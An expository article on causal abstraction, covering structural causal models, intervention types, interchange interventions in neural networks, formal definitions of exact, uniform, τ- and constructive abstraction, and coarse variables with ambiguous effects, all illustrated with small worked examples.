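# Learning coarse causal models that match how complex systems respond to interventions

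## Causal models, interventions and coarse descriptions

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a small causal model correctly summarises a much more detailed one. The detailed, or low-level, model represents every part of a system, such as each neuron of an artificial neural network or each particle in a physics simulation. The coarse, or high-level, model has only a handful of variables. It is a good summary if it predicts what the system does after someone changes part of it. Researchers have applied the theory to weather patterns, human brains, batteries and epidemics, but most current work concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained neural networks run.

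*Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) describes a set of masses joined by springs, with outside forces pushing on each mass. Predicting the path of every mass requires solving many coupled equations. But the sum of all the horizontal pushes over time is enough to predict the horizontal speed of the centre of mass at the end of the experiment. A coarse model based on this sum leaves out nearly everything about the system and still predicts that speed correctly for any combination of pushes.

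### Structural causal models

Both the detailed and the coarse description take the form of a structural causal model. Such a model contains exogenous variables, whose values come from outside, and endogenous variables, whose values the model computes. Each endogenous variable has one rule, which computes it from other variables, its parents. A program that adds three numbers is a small example:

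S = a + b
T = S + c

Here a, b and c are exogenous, and S and T are endogenous. When a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, S is 3 and T is 6. The equals sign in the model's equations assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left. Algebra would also allow b = S − a, but in the causal model changing S does not change b.

The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose rule depends on it. Here, the arrows go from a and b to S, and from S and c to T. There is no arrow from a to T, because a affects T only through S. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) derive the graph from the rules. They define Y as a parent of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y changes the value that the rule for X returns. A rule that multiplies a variable by zero therefore creates no arrow from that variable.

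If the graph has no cycles, the inputs determine every other value, and computing the variables in order gives these values. Models with cycles may have several solutions or none. The rules can be deterministic even when the values are random. If a, b and c come from a probability distribution, S and T have distributions too.

### Hard, soft and shift interventions

An intervention changes one or more rules and leaves the others alone. The table gives three interventions on S in the adding program, with inputs 1, 2 and 3.

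| Intervention on S | New rule | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | S = a + b | 3 | 6 |
| Hard | S = 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Soft | S = a × b | 2 | 5 |
| Shift | S = a + b + 4 | 7 | 10 |

A hard intervention fixes the variable to a value. This removes the arrows into S, so a and b no longer affect anything downstream. The usual notation, do(S = 10), comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A soft intervention replaces the rule with another. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat a hard intervention as a soft intervention whose new rule is a constant, while Kekić and colleagues reserve "soft" for changes that keep the same set of parents. A shift intervention adds a constant to the old rule's output.

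The choice matters most when several interventions happen at once. Suppose someone raises a by 5 and also holds S at 10. T is 13 with or without the change to a, because the hard intervention on S hides that change. If they instead raise a by 5 and shift S by 4, T rises from 6 to 15, which reflects both changes. Kekić and colleagues prefer shifts because the chance that one hard intervention masks another grows with the number of variables. Shifts also suit many physical systems better; for example, a push on a moving body alters its later path but does not erase the speed it already had.

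Two hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order. If both are on the same variable, only the later one takes effect, whereas two shifts on the same variable add up.

### Neural networks as causal models

A neural network computes its output in steps, and each step is a rule. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses a network with two hidden layers as its running example:

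H₁ = f₁(X)
H₂ = f₂(H₁)
Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the network's input, which makes it the exogenous variable. H₁ and H₂ are the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer's neurons produce, and Y is the output. The functions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are fixed once training ends. Setting one neuron in H₂ to zero is a hard intervention, and replacing a group of neurons' computation with a simpler function of the same inputs is a soft one. After either change, the rest of the network runs forward as usual.

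Large language models can also be read as causal models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) does this for the transformer, the design behind most of these models. The text is the exogenous input, the activations at each layer and text position are endogenous variables, and the computation graph is the causal graph. In the models it describes, activations at one position never depend on later positions, so the graph has no arrows from later positions to earlier ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this view of networks as standard in mechanistic interpretability.

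Neural networks are unusually easy to study causally because, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out, a researcher can measure and set every variable with perfect precision. Researchers therefore don't have the usual worry that an unseen cause drives two variables at once. In a brain, a neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons and can disturb them only crudely.

Someone who has a network's weights already knows, in one sense, every causal fact about it, but explaining the network requires a description with fewer variables, in terms that a person can follow. Intervening on single neurons does little by itself to provide one. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that such interventions reveal a causal link from each neuron to all the neurons downstream, and so reproduce the architecture that the researcher started with.

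The causal model of a network describes the network's computation, not the causes at work in the outside world. For example, a network might predict lung disease from a patient's smoking history and finger colour. Changing the finger colour in the input may change the prediction, which is a real causal effect inside the network, but cleaning the patient's fingers would not treat the disease. The causal graphs also differ, because smoking stains fingers but a standard network has no arrows between its inputs. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) therefore proposes adding these connections by hand, from knowledge of the subject. McGrath and colleagues also caution that treating a network as a causal model does not imply that the network has learned a causal model of its training data, or that it reasons causally.

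Programs and circuits can also be treated as causal models. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the example of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The tape cells are the variables, and an intervention fixes the symbol in a cell so that the machine can't rewrite it. A proposed algorithm and the network that may be running it are then both causal models, so one can intervene on both and compare the results.

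### Interchange interventions

To compare a network with an algorithm, we have to know which change to the network corresponds to a given change in the algorithm. Setting S to 9 is easy in the adding program, but in a network that adds three numbers, nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations stands for 9, if any does.

The interchange intervention is a hard intervention that avoids this problem by taking its value from another run of the system. We choose a part of the system and two inputs, a base and a source. We run the system on the source input and record the value of the chosen part. Then we run the system on the base input with that part held at the recorded value, let everything downstream compute as usual, and read off the output. More elaborate versions take the values of different parts from different source inputs.

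Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate the operation with three-number addition. The base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6). In the adding program, S takes the value 4 + 5 = 9 from the source, and adding the base's 3 gives 12 instead of 6. Suppose a network does the same task and someone thinks a group of its neurons holds a + b. Copying that group's activations from the source run into the base run should also change the answer to 12. If the network and the program agree for every pair of inputs, the group plays the same causal role as S. Even with digits from 0 to 9, there are a thousand inputs and a million pairs, so for larger tasks researchers test a sample and report the share of agreements, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

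The method's names include activation patching and resampling ablation. One advantage is that the part actually produces the copied value on some input, whereas it might never produce an arbitrary value such as zero. However, the copied value and the values in the rest of the network may still form a combination that no single input would produce.

McGrath and colleagues used the operation to study factual recall in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts were unfinished statements, such as an athlete's name followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention layer, a component that moves information between positions in the text, with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the original answer than it had in the undisturbed run, which partly compensated for the replacement. The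 effects varied considerably with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so they averaged over 15 of them. For most layers, the layer's direct contribution to the answer was a poor predictor of the effect of replacing its output, so a coarse model that records only how much each part normally contributes would not capture these effects.

### Why matching outputs is not enough

Any program that adds three numbers correctly gives the same outputs as any other. Consider these two:

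| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate sum | S = a + b | R = b + c |
| Output | T = S + c | T = a + R |

No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish Program 1 from Program 2, but an intervention on the intermediate sum can. With inputs 1, 2 and 3, setting the sum to 10 gives 10 + 3 = 13 in Program 1 and 1 + 10 = 11 in Program 2. While the sum is held at 10, changing a has no effect on Program 1's output, and changing c has no effect on Program 2's.

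Some interventions do not distinguish the two programs. Shifting the intermediate sum by 4 raises the output to 10 in both. The interchange intervention with base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6) also gives the same output in both, since Program 1 computes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 and Program 2 computes 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The outputs match whenever a and c change by the same amount from base to source. With a source of (4, 5, 9), Program 1 gives 12 and Program 2 gives 15. A claim that two models agree is therefore always about some set of interventions, and a set that is too small or badly chosen can hide a real difference.

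A trained network may not exactly run any of the programs proposed to describe it. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They then used interchange interventions to test what each layer held. Up to about layer 4 the three numbers were still separate, and by layer 11 only the full sum remained. In between, the hypothesis that the network starts by adding the first two numbers did better than the other two pairings, perhaps because the model processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. But that hypothesis was only partly accurate, and the researchers concluded that the layers hold different quantities for different inputs. They could also test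 only a short list of candidate algorithms, because infinitely many fit any input-output task if useless steps are allowed.

Finding the intermediate sum somewhere in the activations would not show that the network uses it either. A common technique, probing, trains a small separate model to read a quantity off a network's activations, but a probe only detects a correlation. In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues construct a simple network in which a probe succeeds although the information it reads has no effect on the output.

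The difference matters to anyone who wants to alter a system. Someone who believes a network runs Program 1 will expect a certain edit to its activations to change the answer in a certain way. If the network runs Program 2 instead, the edit will not have the expected effect, even if Program 1 matched all the earlier outputs.

### Testing a model, learning a map, discovering a model

The literature on causal abstraction covers three tasks that are easy to confuse because each ends with a coarse model and a claim that it matches a detailed one. The tasks differ in what the researcher starts with.

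In testing, the researcher already has a coarse model and wants to know whether the system implements it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues first state the hypothesis as a causal model, then search for the parts of the network that might correspond to its variables, and finally check the match with interchange interventions. The coarse model usually comes from someone who understands the task. This is reasonable for addition but much less so for predicting how proteins fold, an example that Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) use in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* to show the limits of the approach.

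To learn a map between levels, a researcher starts with a detailed and a coarse model of the same system, or data from each. The goal is to find a function that translates detailed values into coarse ones so that interventions at the two levels have matching effects. For example, a laboratory might have fine-grained measurements of a battery and a simpler model of the same battery, but no exact rule for getting from one to the other. The coarse variables are already given, so the researcher only has to learn how they relate to the detailed ones.

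In discovery, the researcher has only the detailed system and has to find the coarse variables, the rules that connect them and the map together. Saulus and colleagues attempt this from low-level measurements alone. They need extra assumptions because many different coarse models could otherwise qualify. The main one is that the detailed variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors.

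Methods do not always stay within one task. Kekić and colleagues do discovery with part of the answer specified in advance. They fix the outcome they want to explain and the shape of the coarse graph, in which several independent causes point to that outcome, and then learn the causes. Testing now often involves learning too. In the experiments on GPT-2 small, Pîslar and colleagues started with a proposed way of adding but did not know where the network might store the intermediate sum, so they trained a map to find it, using the proposed model's predictions as the training signal. A high score in such an experiment depends on both the hypothesis and how much freedom the map had to make the hypothesis fit.

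## When a coarse model agrees exactly with a detailed one

Testing, learning and discovery all require a definition of when two causal models agree. The oldest one in common use is the exact transformation. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) introduced it to decide when two models can both be causal descriptions of the same system. Most later definitions are stricter, because an exact transformation can also exist between some models that have little to do with each other.

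### Exact transformations

The definition starts with a low-level model, a high-level model and a list of allowed hard interventions for each. The lists usually include the null intervention, which means leaving the system alone. Two maps connect the models. The state map τ turns a complete setting of the low-level variables into a complete setting of the high-level ones. The intervention map ω assigns a high-level intervention to each low-level intervention on the list. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level model if

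P_H(ω(i)) = τ(P_L(i)) for every allowed low-level intervention i.

P_L(i) is the probability distribution of the low-level variables after intervention i, and P_H(ω(i)) is the distribution of the high-level variables after the matching intervention. To push P_L(i) through τ, we apply τ to each low-level outcome and add up the probabilities of outcomes that give the same high-level setting. The equation formalizes interventional consistency, which means that intervening in the low-level model and then coarsening the result gives the same distribution as making the matching intervention in the high-level model.

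Suppose the low-level model has two variables X₁ and X₂ that can each be 0, 1 or 2, and a third variable Y = X₁ + X₂. If nobody intervenes, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair draws from 0 and 1. The high-level model replaces X₁ and X₂ with their total T and uses the rule Y = T. Without intervention, T is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

Setting X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2 makes both the total and Y equal to 3. Setting T = 3 in the high-level model does the same, so the two interventions match. Setting X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1 also matches T = 3. Both settings match only because Y depends on the total alone. If Y were X₁ + 2X₂, the two settings would give 5 and 4, so setting T = 3 would not determine Y.

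Suppose someone sets X₁ = 1 and leaves X₂ alone. The total is then 1 or 2, with equal probability, and so is Y. A hard intervention on T or Y would make that variable constant, but neither is constant here. The null intervention doesn't match either, since it sometimes gives a total of 0. Rubenstein and colleagues note more generally that if a low-level intervention makes no high-level variable constant, no hard high-level intervention can reproduce it.

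The high-level model is therefore an exact transformation if the only allowed interventions are the null intervention and joint settings of X₁ and X₂. It stops being one if we also allow "set X₁ = 1", even though neither model's rules change. As with the two adding programs, consistency always depends on which interventions are allowed.

### Surjectivity and order

Besides the equation, the definition places two conditions on ω. First, ω must be surjective, so every allowed high-level intervention matches at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the coarse model could include interventions that nobody can carry out.

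Second, ω must preserve order. One intervention comes before another if the later one fixes the same variables to the same values, and possibly fixes more. For example, "set X₂ = 0" comes before "set X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 0", because an experimenter can do the first and then add to it. The matching high-level interventions must be in the same order.

Two examples from Rubenstein and colleagues, which also use a sum, show what goes wrong otherwise. In one, X₂ always equals −X₁ unless someone intervenes, so the undisturbed total T is always 0. Setting X₂ = 0 breaks this link, and T then varies with X₁. We can build a high-level model in which T varies in the same way when nobody intervenes. Every distribution then matches if ω maps the undisturbed low-level system to "set T = 0" and "set X₂ = 0" to the null intervention. But the high-level model then describes the undisturbed system as manipulated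 and the manipulated system as undisturbed.

Requiring the two models' null interventions to match solves only part of the problem. In the other example, X₁ is always 1 and X₂ varies. Setting X₂ = 0 gives a total of 1, and setting both variables to 0 gives a total of 0, so these interventions match "set T = 1" and "set T = 0". An experimenter who has set X₂ = 0 can then also set X₁ = 0. In the coarse model, the corresponding step from T = 1 to T = 0 requires undoing the first intervention. Someone reasoning with the coarse model would wrongly conclude that the two manipulations conflict.

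### Three simplifications that are exact

Averaging can be exact even when the parts behave differently. Suppose two causes determine two effects:

Z₁ = W₁ + 3W₂
Z₂ = 2W₁

Setting (W₁, W₂) to (1, 0) gives effects of 1 and 2, while (0, 1) gives 3 and 0, so the average effect is 1.5 in both cases. Each unit of either cause adds 3 units in total to the effects, so the average effect is always 3 times the average cause. If there are n causes and m effects, and each unit of a cause adds a total of a to the effects, the coarse rule multiplies the average cause by na/m, as Beckers and Halpern (2018) state in *Abstracting Causal Models*; the 2017 paper leaves out the factor n. The allowed interventions fix all the causes, all the effects or both, so fixing W₁ alone is not allowed.

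A second simplification replaces a process in time with its resting state. Suppose two quantities influence each other so that, at each step, each becomes half of the other's previous value plus a constant input. Their values settle down, and the state map keeps only the limits:

Y₁ = ½Y₂ + E₁
Y₂ = ½Y₁ + E₂

The high-level graph has a cycle, although the low-level graph has none because it has a separate variable for each quantity at each moment. Rubenstein and colleagues see this as one way to make sense of cyclic causal models. The interventions allowed here hold a quantity at one value for all time, so they exclude a brief push.

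The third simplification leaves variables out. This is exact for variables that affect nothing else in the model. In models without cycles, it is also exact for variables that nobody intervenes on. If an omitted variable influenced two of the remaining ones, the exogenous inputs of those two may become correlated.

If one model is an exact transformation of a second, and the second is an exact transformation of a third, then the first is also an exact transformation of the third. A researcher can therefore simplify a system in several steps and check each step separately.

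### Uniform transformations

An exact transformation only requires probability distributions to match, so the models can still differ on values that have probability zero. Suppose the low-level rule is Y = X², the high-level rule is Y = X, and X is always 0 or 1. If the only allowed intervention is the null one, the models match exactly, but they would disagree if X were 2.

Beckers and Halpern give an extreme example of this problem. They take any two models, give each a single possible input, and allow only the null intervention, so each model has only one outcome. A state map that sends every state of the first model to the second model's outcome makes the second an exact transformation of the first. A similar map in the other direction makes the first an exact transformation of the second, so even unrelated models, such as those of a heart and a traffic light, would each count as a coarse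 version of the other.

Their remedy is the uniform transformation. It requires that for every distribution of the low-level inputs, some distribution of the high-level inputs makes the transformation exact. When the list of allowed interventions is countable, this is equivalent to the existence of a third map, τ_U, which translates low-level inputs u into high-level inputs so that

τ(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i)).

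M_L(u, i) is the outcome of the low-level model with inputs u after intervention i, and M_H is the same for the high-level model. The two models must now agree for each input separately, so a convenient choice of distribution can no longer hide a difference between their rules. Saulus and colleagues require the models they discover to satisfy this version.

### τ-abstraction

A uniform transformation still leaves the researcher a lot of freedom in choosing ω. Beckers and Halpern show the problem with two models that have the same binary variables:

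| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for X₁ | X₁ = U₁ | X₁ = U₁ |
| Rule for X₂ | X₂ = X₁ | X₂ = U₂ |
| Allowed interventions | Set X₁ to 0 or 1 | Set X₁ and X₂ to the same value |

X₁ causes X₂ in Model 1 but not in Model 2. But every allowed intervention, in either model, leaves the two variables equal. If the state map leaves every variable unchanged and ω pairs "set X₁ = 0" with "set X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 0", each model is a uniform transformation of the other. The pairing is suspicious because such a state map should also leave every intervention unchanged.

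Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. For a given low-level intervention, we take every complete low-level setting compatible with it, including settings that the model's rules would never produce, and apply τ to each. If the results are exactly the settings compatible with some high-level intervention, ω maps the low-level intervention to that one. At most one high-level intervention can meet this condition. If none does, ω is undefined for the low-level intervention, which then can't be on the list of allowed interventions.

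In the example with the total, setting X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2 leaves only Y open. The translated settings have T = 3 and any value of Y, which are exactly the settings compatible with "set T = 3". Setting X₁ = 1 alone leaves X₂ free to be 0, 1 or 2, so T can be 1, 2 or 3. No hard intervention leaves exactly these three values of T open, so there is no match. This time the argument uses only the ranges of the variables, not their probabilities.

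The definition of a uniform transformation also allows the supposedly coarse model to contain more detail than the model it summarises. For example, we can extend any model with a switch that affects all its other variables. The old rules apply when the switch is on, and any rules can apply when it is off. If the state map τ always sets the switch to on, the larger model is a uniform transformation of the smaller one, even though half of its detail is arbitrary. Requiring τ to be surjective excludes such cases, because every high-level state must then describe at least one low-level state.

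A τ-abstraction requires the state map and the input map to be surjective, the models to agree for each input, and the high-level list to contain exactly the interventions that the derived ω produces. A framework in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) also avoids a separate choice of ω. Its basic objects are the probability distributions that result from interventions, rather than the rules, and a single map determines how these distributions translate.

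### Strong τ-abstraction

The researcher still chooses the list of low-level interventions, and a short list can miss causal differences between models. Suppose one model has the rules X₁ = U and X₂ = X₁, and another has X₂ = U and X₁ = X₂. The causal arrow between X₁ and X₂ points in opposite directions, but without intervention both variables equal U in both models. If the list contains only the null intervention, each model is therefore a τ-abstraction of the other. Setting X₁ = 0 when U = 1 would reveal the difference, because X₂ becomes 0 in the first model and stays 1 in the second.

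A strong τ-abstraction fixes both lists of interventions instead of leaving them to be chosen. The low-level list contains every intervention for which the derived ω is defined, and the resulting high-level list must contain every possible hard intervention on the high-level variables. Abstraction is then a relation between the two sets of rules. Beckers and Halpern arrive at this definition by taking the largest possible lists, not by finding a counterexample to τ-abstraction, and they describe several cases in which it is too strict.

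Strong abstraction fails in a simple model of an object in the earth's gravitational field. The low-level variables are the object's velocity v, height h and mass m. The high-level variables are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and its potential energy, 9.81mh. Setting only the mass leaves every pair of energies possible with a suitable velocity and height, so the derived ω maps this intervention to doing nothing. But doubling the mass while velocity and height stay the same doubles both energies, so the two models disagree. A τ-abstraction still exists if the low-level interventions are limited to the null intervention and joint settings of all three variables.

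The same difficulty affects the total T if X₁ and X₂ can be any integers. Setting X₁ = 1 then leaves every total possible, so ω pairs this intervention with doing nothing, even though it usually changes the total. The example satisfies the strong definition only because its variables have a limited range.

A second case has a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. One high-level variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. Setting the upper count to 5,000 therefore rules out a left count of 0, so the left count is not free to take any value. The high-level model is a useful τ-abstraction if people always set both counts together. It is not a strong τ-abstraction, because some high-level interventions have no low-level counterpart. Replacing the two counts with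 a single count of the black pixels in both halves together solves the problem.

### Constructive abstraction

The pixel counts overlap, and overlap also causes a problem in a smaller example. Suppose three independent binary variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, determine two high-level ones, where Y₁ is 1 if X₁ or X₃ is 1, and Y₂ is 1 if X₂ or X₃ is 1. Setting X₃ = 0 leaves all four combinations of Y₁ and Y₂ possible, so the derived ω again pairs it with the null intervention, even though it makes the combination (0, 0) more likely.

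A constructive abstraction divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus an optional group to ignore. Each high-level variable is a function of only the variables in its own group. Beckers and Halpern define constructive abstraction as a special case of strong abstraction and expect it to be the most common kind in practice. They conjectured, but had not proved, that every strong abstraction is constructive under a few minor technical conditions.

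One example is a vote by 99 people on a proposition. A campaign can influence the vote by running either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only the number of votes in favour from each group and whether the proposition passes. If the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, the high-level model is an exact transformation. To make the abstraction constructive, we also allow interventions that fix all 33 votes in a group. Suppose an intervention fixes the first group's votes so that 20 are in favour, and the other groups produce 15 and 16 votes in favour. The total is 51, so the proposition passes. Setting the first group's count to 20 in the high-level model gives the same result. Fixing one person's vote has no high-level counterpart, because the other 32 people in the group can still vote either way.

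Geiger and colleagues break constructive abstraction down into three operations: leaving variables out, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. The voting example uses the last two, merging the 33 votes in a group into one variable and all the voting patterns with the same count into one value.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate the definition in terms of the high-level variables. For every set of these variables, fixing the corresponding groups in the low-level model to any values and then applying τ must give the same result as fixing the variables to the corresponding values in the high-level model. The condition does not cover interventions on only part of a group, so the total can meet it even if the high-level model has no match for setting X₁ alone.

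"Any values" includes combinations that the low-level model never produces. Lorenz and Tull also define an interchange abstraction, which requires agreement only when the values in each group come from actual runs of the low-level model. This is the condition that researchers can test with interchange interventions on a neural network. It is weaker than constructive abstraction, so two models can satisfy it and still disagree when a group is set to values that no run produces.

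### Soft interventions

All the definitions so far match hard interventions with hard interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two levels can use different types. In one of its examples, a low-level model multiplies two integers, and the high-level model records only whether each number is even. A product is even if at least one factor is even, so the high-level rule is a logical "or". A soft intervention that doubles the second integer makes it even whatever its input was. In the high-level model, this corresponds to a hard intervention that sets "the second number is even" to true.

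The reverse can also happen. A binary adder takes two bits, X₁ and X₂, and produces a two-bit sum. The high-level model has the same two inputs, now called Y₁ and Y₂, and a single number Y₃ = Y₁ + Y₂. Suppose someone fixes the last bit of the sum to 1. That is a hard intervention on one bit, but Y₃ still depends on the other bit, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The high-level rule becomes Y₃ = 2Y₁Y₂ + 1:

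| Inputs | Y₃ before | Y₃ with the last bit fixed to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the example with the total, a soft intervention can also match "set X₁ = 1" if the high-level model keeps the two exogenous inputs U₁ and U₂ separate. The undisturbed rule is then T = U₁ + U₂, and the soft intervention replaces it with T = 1 + U₂. If the high-level model keeps only the sum of the inputs, no such rule exists. When U₁ + U₂ = 1, the new total should be 2 if U₂ is 1 and 1 if U₂ is 0, but a rule based only on the sum would give the same total in both cases.

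Allowing soft interventions in the high-level model creates a new ambiguity. Massidda and colleagues change the parity example so that the two integers are never both odd, and replace the multiplication with addition. A sum is even if both numbers are even or both are odd, so the matching high-level rule could be "the two parities are equal". But it could also be "both numbers are even", because the two rules differ only when both numbers are odd, which never happens. Both rules agree with the detailed model on every input, so exact agreement doesn't determine which one ω should map the intervention to.

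They solve this by comparing the rules on every setting of the variables, including settings that no input produces. If both integers are set to 1, the sum is 2, which is even. The rule about equal parities gives the right answer and the other rule does not, so only one match remains. This requirement always makes ω unique, and when every high-level variable has its own group, there is also a recipe for computing ω. We take the high-level values of a variable's causes, choose any low-level values that translate into them, run the altered low-level rules for the group, and translate the result back. The adder's new rule comes from this recipe. However, the choice of ω can now depend on how the low-level rules behave in states the system never reaches.

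Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions that build the new rule from the old one, as a shift does. One of their examples fixes a single digit of a number. Setting the tens digit to 0 turns 472 into 402, while the other digits still respond to their causes. This behaves exactly like a hard intervention on a variable called "the tens digit", although it is not a hard intervention on the whole number. The match holds even when someone sets several digits in turn. Such interventions are useful when one low-level variable carries parts of several high-level ones, as neurons often do. They are the basis for abstraction through an alignment map.

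### Agreement rule by rule

Constructive abstraction compares the two models' overall behavior after an intervention and does not require each high-level rule to correspond to an identifiable part of the low-level model. Lorenz and Tull add this requirement and call the result a component-level abstraction, or a mechanism-level abstraction when both models are causal. The rule for each high-level variable must match a piece of the low-level model whose inputs are the groups of low-level variables for that variable's causes and whose output is the group for the variable itself. Running that piece and then translating its output must give the same result as translating its inputs and then applying the high-level rule.

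The voting example meets this standard. The rule for the first group's count corresponds to applying the 33 individual voting rules side by side and then summing the results.

Lorenz and Tull prove that whether a constructive abstraction extends to individual rules depends only on how the groups are arranged in the low-level graph. For each high-level variable, we collect all the low-level variables that can influence its group by a path that avoids the groups for its high-level causes. If all the rules are deterministic, as in most neural networks, the abstraction extends only if none of the collected variables belongs to another high-level variable's group. If rules can involve chance, the collections for different high-level variables must not overlap.

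The first condition fails when the low-level model has a connection that the high-level model leaves out. Suppose the high-level variables X and Y are unrelated, but the group for Y contains a copy of X that the state map ignores. Every intervention on whole groups gives matching results, so the abstraction is constructive. But Y has no causes in the high-level model, while any part of the low-level model that computes Y's whole group needs X as an input, so no part of the low-level model can correspond to the rule for Y.

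The stricter condition for rules that involve chance concerns shared intermediate steps. In another of Lorenz and Tull's examples, W determines Z, and Z determines both X and Y. The high-level model leaves out Z and has arrows from W directly to X and Y, so the rules for X and Y must each compute Z separately. If Z's rule is deterministic, both computations give the same value, but if it is random, they could give different values. Putting Z in the same group as W solves the problem because the high-level model then computes Z only once.

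Checking a mechanism-level abstraction doesn't require simulating any interventions. If each high-level rule matches its low-level counterpart and the pieces fit together into the whole low-level model, the two models also agree under interventions. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice have this property.

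## Coarse variables whose manipulation is ambiguous

Exact agreement requires each coarse intervention to have one definite result. Many familiar coarse variables lack one because they combine components with different effects. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) uses total cholesterol as an example. Suppose researchers notice that people with high cholesterol have more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. Unknown to them, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. Two diets can lower total cholesterol by the same amount but change LDL and HDL in different proportions, so experiments with different diets give different results.

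Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when its value does not settle the values of the underlying variables that have the effects. They give these invented numbers:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

In the example population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so about 48% have heart disease. Setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could lower that share to 10% or raise it to 80%.

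Someone asked for the effect of a medium total could report both numbers, average them using a guess about how common each underlying state is, or reply that the effect is unknown. Spirtes and Scheines accept all three answers and object only to giving one number as if there were no other. A randomised trial of a single drug would lead to this error, because the drug changes HDL and LDL in its own particular way, and the trial's data would not show that another drug could reach the same total with the opposite effect.

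A manipulation can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 for a low, medium or high total, however the total is made up, so setting the total to medium always gives 0.3. But high HDL raises the chance of another disease from 0.2 to 0.9, so the effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on whether HDL is high. Methods that infer causes from observational data wrongly conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on the other disease if they assume that manipulations are unambiguous, and can draw no conclusion if they allow for ambiguity.

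### A sum with two effects

The total T = X₁ + X₂ is ambiguous in the same way when the outcome is Y = X₁ + 2X₂. Since Y = T + X₂, T alone does not determine Y. For example, a total of 3 gives Y = 5 in the state (1, 2) and Y = 4 in (2, 1). Raising T by 1 adds 1 to Y if only X₁ increases, and 2 if only X₂ increases. If X₁ rises by 2 and X₂ falls by 1, T also rises by 1, but Y does not change.

Researchers can choose a different coarse variable, assume that such cases do not arise, or change what it means to set T to 3.

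### Merging only states with the same effect

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, build the coarse variable from the effects themselves. Their approach, causal feature learning, starts with images that influence some behaviour B, such as whether a person responds to a picture. Two images i and j belong to the same class if

P(B | man(i)) = P(B | man(j)).

The operation man(i) changes the pixels to those of image i and alters nothing else in the world. The causal partition puts images in the same class when they have the same effect on B, and the coarse variable records only which class an image is in. Setting this variable to a given class is therefore unambiguous with respect to B.

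If X₁ and X₂ can each be 0, 1 or 2, the causal partition for Y groups their nine states into seven classes, one for each value of Y from 0 to 6. It separates (1, 2) from (2, 1) but merges (2, 1) with (0, 2), because both give Y = 4. This simplifies less than the total X₁ + X₂, which has only five values, and it mostly restates the rule for Y. In the first cholesterol example, all four combinations of HDL and LDL have different effects on heart disease, so the causal partition merges none of them.

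Testing every image by experiment would take far too long, so Chalupka and colleagues begin with observational data. Their observational partition groups images that predict the behaviour equally well, even if they differ in how they affect it. In their running example, an image can contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. A hidden cause produces the vertical bars and also makes the behaviour more likely. A separate hidden cause produces the horizontal bars, which themselves make the behaviour more likely. Both kinds of bar therefore predict the behaviour, but adding a vertical bar to an image does not affect the behaviour. The observational partition has four classes, one for each combination of bars, while the causal partition has two, images with a horizontal bar and images without one.

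Under their Causal Coarsening Theorem, almost all models of this kind that produce a given observational partition have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. Images that predict the same probability of the behaviour therefore almost always have the same effect on it, so one experiment per observational class is enough to find the causal classes. "Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities. An exception requires two images with different effects and hidden causes whose influence exactly cancels the difference. The theorem concerns exact probabilities, so a researcher with limited data still has to decide which estimates count as equal.

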